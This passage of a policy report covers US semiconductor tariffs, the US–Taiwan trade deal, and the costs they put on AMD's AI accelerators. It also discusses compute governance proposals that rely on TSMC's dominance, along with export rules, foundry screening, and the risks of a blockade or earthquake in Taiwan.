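The duty does not apply to AMD's two newest generations of AI chips because they are too fast. The proclamation names no products, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the MI325X and Nvidia's H200 among the chips covered. The H200 falls within the proclamation's first performance band, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

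### Chips bound for China

The tariff's bands, which cover two older chips but not the newest ones, make sense as a way to collect money on sales to China. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%, and that the same approach would apply to AMD. The Commerce Department's export rule of January 2026 then made licenses possible for chips of roughly this class, provided a laboratory in the United States tested them first. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States on its way to China, and the duty is due when it does.

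Two other features of the proclamation fit this reading. It exempts most uses inside the United States, so White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as aimed at chips not intended for use there. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can usually claim when they re-export goods. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an import duty on chips that are later re-exported raises the same money.

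AMD designed the MI308 accelerator for China under the 2023 export limits. In August 2025, the Trump administration said it would license MI308 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and Su said that December that AMD was prepared to pay. The January duty does not apply to the MI308 because the chip's TPP is far below either band the duty covers. The duty would apply if AMD sold the more powerful MI325X to China through the new licensing route.

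### The data center exemption and the next tariff

The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, research, repairs, startups, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses. It defines a data center as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. That load equals more than 400 Helios racks at 250 kW each. The operator of a smaller facility would have to qualify under another exemption, such as the one for startups.

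The exemption may not last. Under the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary had to update the president on the data center chip market by July 1 so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had published no such update by August 27, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). It did not have to publish one, however, and the secretary may have reported privately. By early December, the government appeared to have announced no change to the exemption.

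Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the exemption with letting $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. This probably overstates the exemption's effect. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, like the MI355X, have a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, which is above both bands, so most new AI servers would avoid the duty even without the exemption. The main tariff risk to AMD is a change in the bands. If the duty had applied to the full value of those imports, importers would have owed about $36 billion in six months.

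Stan reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a 25% tariff on data centers would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The group also estimates that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. It represents large technology companies that would pay the tariff, so these numbers are best read as one side's case.

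The January proclamation set out a second, wider phase of tariffs, with "significant" duties on semiconductors in general and relief for companies that invest in American production. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the administration was working on a "targeted" policy under which companies that produced in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described the same plan as a broad tariff. South Korea's presidential office responded the next day that no details were final, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026). The administration does not appear to have imposed the new tariff by early December.

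Because AMD doesn't manufacture its own chips, it would get tariff relief under Lutnick's distinction only if the rules counted TSMC's investment toward imports by TSMC's customers.

### The deal with Taiwan and the Section 301 duties

The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 ties TSMC's tariff relief to how much it builds in the United States. Under terms the Commerce Department published that month, a Taiwanese company building new US chip capacity may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. The allowance drops to 1.5 times when construction ends, so a company would have to keep starting new plants to keep the higher allowance. For example, a company adding capacity for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 a month afterward.

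The allowance belongs to the chip manufacturer, but the company importing a finished accelerator or rack may be AMD, a server builder or a cloud provider. The published terms did not specify how TSMC would divide its allowance among customers. If the allowance ran short, AMD would compete with Nvidia and Apple for tariff relief as well as wafers.

In July 2026, the United States also announced duties on 60 economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair trade practices. "Certain goods" from Taiwan face a 10% rate, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). It is unclear whether those goods include chips or servers. If they do, an importer might have to pay both duties, because the January proclamation does not list Section 301 among the tariffs it replaces.

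### An illustrative accelerator

If an accelerator costs $20,000 to import and contains $3,000 of logic silicon (illustrative figures, not AMD's costs), making the logic in Arizona adds 5–20% to the $3,000, or $150 to $600. A 25% duty applies to the whole accelerator, including its memory and packaging, and comes to $5,000.

| Where the work is done | Extra cost if the duty applies | Extra cost if exempt |
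|---|---|---|
| Dies and packaging in Taiwan | $5,000 | none |
| Dies in Arizona, packaging in Taiwan | $5,190 to $5,750 | $150 to $600 |
| Dies and packaging in Arizona | $150 to $600, plus the extra cost of US packaging | the same |

With the exemption, the tariff gives AMD no reason to leave Taiwan, so the premium for making dies in Arizona is justified only if AMD values the added resilience enough. Without the exemption, making dies in Arizona still doesn't help if the accelerator has to be packaged in Taiwan, because AMD would pay the premium and then a duty on a slightly more expensive product. US customs law lets some importers deduct the value of American parts assembled abroad, which would cut the duty to $4,250. But that rule covers parts that are ready for assembly, and AMD might struggle to qualify with wafers that still need cutting and bonding.

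AMD would avoid the duty by packaging its accelerators in the United States, and could spend at least $4,400 more per accelerator to do so and still break even. Under the January rules, it could even use dies from Taiwan, because the duty covers computing modules and servers, while bare dies normally enter under another customs heading. A broader semiconductor tariff would probably cover those dies and imported HBM as well.

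### Whether tariffs bring production to Arizona sooner

TSMC's spending is the best evidence that tariffs speed relocation. The company committed $200 billion of its $265 billion after Trump returned to office and began threatening chip tariffs, and the Commerce Department credits the latest $100 billion to the January deal. The allowance in that deal directly rewards each new plant, so a company that might otherwise delay a factory for five years has a reason to start now, even if no one ever pays the duty.

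Much of the move to Arizona began before these tariffs. TSMC announced its first plant there in 2020. By November 2024, it had plans for three, supported by a $6.6 billion federal award, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Lee notes that AMD's plans also predate Trump's return to office. TSMC attributed the earlier start of its second plant to customer demand. The effect of the tariffs is hard to separate from that of the AI boom, which gave TSMC reason to build in several places at once.

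Tariffs also take effect much faster than TSMC can build plants. Importers have to pay a new duty at once, while TSMC's second Arizona plant, where the building was finished in 2025, will not make chips in volume until the second half of 2027. Chinese analysts quoted in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) argue that tariffs alone will not reshape such a global industry and will raise costs throughout it. The article's publisher, the Global Times, is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but AMD's position supports the point about costs.

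The threat of tariffs has probably led TSMC to expand its Arizona plans, but so far it has done little to move production of AMD's accelerators to the United States. If a broad tariff took effect in 2027 without an exemption, AMD would have no American plant able to stack and package an MI455X, so it would have to absorb the duty, pass it on to customers such as OpenAI and Meta, or ship the accelerators to data centers in other countries.

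## What concentration in Taiwan means for compute governance

TSMC's dominance is a supply risk for AMD, but some AI policy researchers see it as an opportunity for compute governance, which means overseeing or limiting AI development through the computing hardware it needs. If one company makes nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI systems, a government that can set conditions for that company can influence who gets to train such systems.

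### The case for governing hardware

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared computing power with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and talent is hard to measure. Hardware is easier to govern because it has four properties:

- **Detectability:** a large training cluster needs thousands of chips, a big building, cooling and tens of megawatts of power.
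- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiability:** officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- **Supply chain concentration:** a few companies control the key steps in making them.

The last property strengthens the other three, since officials can track and withhold chips more easily when there are few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nm and below in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest layers of a chip.

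More recent proposals apply this argument to international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes factory inspections with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, as well as a chain of custody in which companies document each transfer of chips and components. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, inspectors would continuously monitor the use of installed chips at declared sites and have the chips switched off if monitoring could not rule out prohibited training.

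*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies most directly on TSMC's position. Koopmanschap and Barten would track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They expect this to work today because so few companies make advanced chips, HBM and EUV machines. Of the eight proposals they compared, six include tracking chip production, but only three include factory inspections.

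They assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could be decisive here. Inspectors would need the consent of Taiwan's government to work in TSMC's plants, and Taiwan would find it hard to join a treaty because most countries don't recognize it as a state.

### What control at TSMC would mean for AMD

A limit on TSMC's output would restrict both Nvidia and AMD, because both get their wafers and most of their advanced packaging from TSMC. Neither could move an existing design to another foundry in less than about two years. On the analysts' figures for 2026, the two companies account for about 63% of world demand for CoWoS. A restriction on Nvidia alone would usually be harder to enforce, because a buyer that cannot get Nvidia GPUs would naturally turn to AMD.

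AMD adds some supply, because its 2 nm compute dies don't compete with Nvidia's Rubin for wafers. But when 3 nm capacity, packaging or HBM runs short, an extra AMD accelerator can mean one fewer from Nvidia. If TSMC stopped all production, AMD could not fill any of the gap.

AMD's packaging plans also affect where officials could track its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on TSMC's dominance in CoWoS packaging, but AMD is paying ASE, SPIL and Powertech to develop an alternative. As that work grows, a check at TSMC's packaging lines would miss more of AMD's products. TSMC would still make the wafers, so officials would have to start by tracking individual dies and follow them through several companies.

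### How US law reaches TSMC

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced foundry depends on these, so the rule can cover a chip that never enters the United States. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, using American design software. The sale needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office.

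TSMC also has to know who its customer really is. BIS issued the foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025, after TSMC-made chips had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Foundries and packaging contractors must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a company could overcome this presumption in three ways:

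- The US government has approved or authorized the chip's designer.
- The foundry verifies that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.
- One of 24 approved packaging contractors verifies the same thing.

CustomsMobile's June 2025 copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*, lists AMD and Nvidia as approved designers, so the presumption does little to restrict TSMC's work for either company. It mainly screens less familiar designers. The US government controls AMD's accelerators at export instead.

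The two companies face similar rules at that stage too. The January licensing rule for China sales requires both to certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from US customers (BIS, 2026). This gives Washington some influence over how AMD uses its share of TSMC's output, but BIS does not cap that output.

For over a year, it was unclear whether the foundry rule still had legal force. In a July letter to BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule depended on a worldwide license requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that companies with Chinese parents need licenses wherever they are located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*),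 but the guidance did not settle the foundry rule's status.

BIS's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also tightens foundry screening for designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can no longer rely on a transistor count and need approved or authorized status. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

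Under its trade agreement with the United States, Taiwan plans to align its export rules with the US foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). That would give Taiwanese authorities a domestic legal basis for enforcing similar limits.

### Blockade, fuel shortages and earthquakes

The concentration that makes control possible also means that a single event could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. China could cause this with a blockade, without damaging a factory, because TSMC needs imported chemicals, gases and spare parts, and Taiwan imports over 95% of its energy. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply. In 2025 war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a blockade exhausted Taiwan's natural gas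 in about ten days and its coal in about seven weeks.

The 2026 Gulf conflict tested part of this risk. Qatar had supplied roughly 30% of Taiwan's gas, and its tankers must pass through the Strait of Hormuz. In June, Taiwan's state energy company CPC said Qatari shipments could start arriving again in early September as the United States and Iran moved toward a deal to reopen the strait, according to *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026). The conflict then spread to the Red Sea. The government brought forward its winter fuel planning in July, but supply in Taiwan remained stable, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026).

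The main effect was on cost. The state power company expected its fuel bill to rise by more than NT$120 billion (US$3.77 billion) in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). In September, the government postponed a decision on electricity prices and kept current rates through December, so TSMC did not immediately have to pay more for power.

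Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the global economy. Taiwan's economic ministry dismissed his concerns, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The Gulf conflict supports the ministry's confidence that Taiwan could cope with losing one major supplier, since other sellers could still send tankers. It offers little evidence about a blockade, which would stop tankers from every country.

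A war could do longer-lasting damage. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its plants inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers abroad. If the fighting destroyed the plants, replacing the buildings and EUV machines would take years.

Earthquakes are more likely but have so far done much less harm. After the April 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. A smaller one near Tainan in January 2025 cost the company about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. TSMC has plants in several cities, but it makes most of its 3 nm wafers in Tainan and its 2 nm wafers in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. The MI455X needs both kinds of wafer, so a long closure in Tainan could stop its production even if every 2 nm line kept running.

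### What a disruption would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of global output, in the first year. In this scenario, the United States joins the war, Taiwan's chip exports stop, and China's trade with the United States and its allies largely breaks down. Output would fall by 40% in Taiwan, 16.7% in China and 6.7% in the United States. A year-long blockade without a wider war would cost about 5% of global output.

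These figures depend heavily on the assumed sanctions and damage to trade, so they don't measure the cost of losing chips alone. They also predate most of the spending on AI data centers, which has probably made a chip shortage more costly.

A year without TSMC would put about $34 billion of AMD's data center sales at risk, assuming the third-quarter sales rate and not counting anything AMD could sell from stock outside Taiwan. AI developers could keep using their existing accelerators but could add few new ones. A blockade would cut off the production that Washington can control while leaving the output of Chinese foundries largely intact.

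### Whether the chip industry deters an attack

Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, described the chip industry in 2021 as a "silicon shield." The argument is that an attack would badly hurt China's own economy, because its electronics factories need Taiwanese chips, and would give the United States a strong reason to intervene. The Bloomberg estimate supports the first point, since it has China losing more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States.

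But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC's dominance, and its leaders might accept a severe recession to achieve unification. Some American strategists doubt that the chip industry alone deters China. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China could not expect to capture them.

Compute governance may weaken the deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip industry on a Chinese attack. If export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese companies, China has less to lose when TSMC stops making them. It might even see an advantage in cutting off its rivals' supply. But China still depends on Taiwan for many chips that the controls don't cover, so it would still suffer economic damage. The industry probably makes an attack less attractive, but there is no good evidence that it would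 be enough to prevent one.

### Objections to control at the foundry

China can make AI chips without TSMC. Its largest foundry, SMIC, produces Huawei's Ascend accelerators on a 7 nm-class process. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At a TPP of about 12,800 each, their combined TPP would be 7.7 billion. Analysts expected AMD to ship 258,000 MI400-series accelerators that year, which would total more than 25 billion if they all matched the MI455X. On these figures, AMD's accelerators would supply over three times as much peak computing power as Huawei's 910Cs, though Huawei also sells other models.

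Control over TSMC's output can still give the United States and its partners a large advantage, but it cannot enforce a worldwide limit on AI compute unless China agrees to inspections of its own factories. Sastry and colleagues also warn that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a separate supply chain, which would make TSMC less useful as a control point over time.

Foundry screening has already failed on a large scale. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Huawei obtained millions of controlled dies from TSMC through a front company in 2023 and 2024. Concentration can still help enforcement, because a front company would have more manufacturers to try if several could make the same dies. But officials cannot rely on a foundry's paperwork alone. TSMC earns money from each order, so someone without that interest needs to check its customers.

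Even perfect screening would cover only new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to a specific facility. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At 250 kW per Helios rack, the same power would run 2,880 MI455Xs, with at least 1.8 times the combined peak speed of those H100s. As chips improve, more computing power can fit in a building too small for satellites to spot reliably.

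A foundry also cannot know who will rent its chips over the internet. The November rule addresses this separately by requiring a license when an exporter knows that a data center will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Fewer than 120 MI455Xs, or less than two Helios racks, would exceed that threshold.

A different objection is that this system gives one government too much power. Washington can use its control over TSMC's technology for commercial or political ends as well as safety, and it has already made some chip sales to China conditional on receiving a share of the proceeds. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the danger of concentrated power and recommend limiting controls to large-scale AI hardware, reviewing them regularly and adding legal safeguards such as judicial review. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs, though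 each party would then have a powerful veto. These safeguards would help, but the United States would have to accept limits on its own authority, and it has little reason to do so while it holds most of the leverage.

### One company and one place

Control at the foundry works because few companies make the chips, so it could survive moving factories out of Taiwan if the same few companies still ran them. The move would change the danger from a blockade or an earthquake, which depends on where the factories are.

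| Change | Foundries a rule must cover for AMD's accelerators | Effect of a shutdown in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| None | TSMC | AMD's accelerator production stops |
| AMD moves packaging to ASE or Powertech in Taiwan | TSMC | production still stops |
| TSMC makes and packages some of them in Arizona | TSMC | the Arizona share can continue if HBM and other parts are available |
| AMD adds Samsung in South Korea or Texas | TSMC and Samsung | products designed for Samsung can continue if packaging is also outside Taiwan |

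TSMC's Arizona plants change where chips are made far more than who controls their production. US inspectors could enter the Phoenix plants under American law without Taiwan's cooperation, but TSMC would still hold the process knowledge. Around 70% of TSMC's most advanced capacity would still be outside Arizona when the announced plants are complete, so most of the geographic risk would remain.

If AMD moved production to Samsung, regulators would have a second foundry to supervise, but the foreign direct product rule could still apply because Samsung also uses American equipment and software. Governments that want both control and a secure supply would probably be better off with a few closely supervised foundries in different countries than with a single company in Taiwan.
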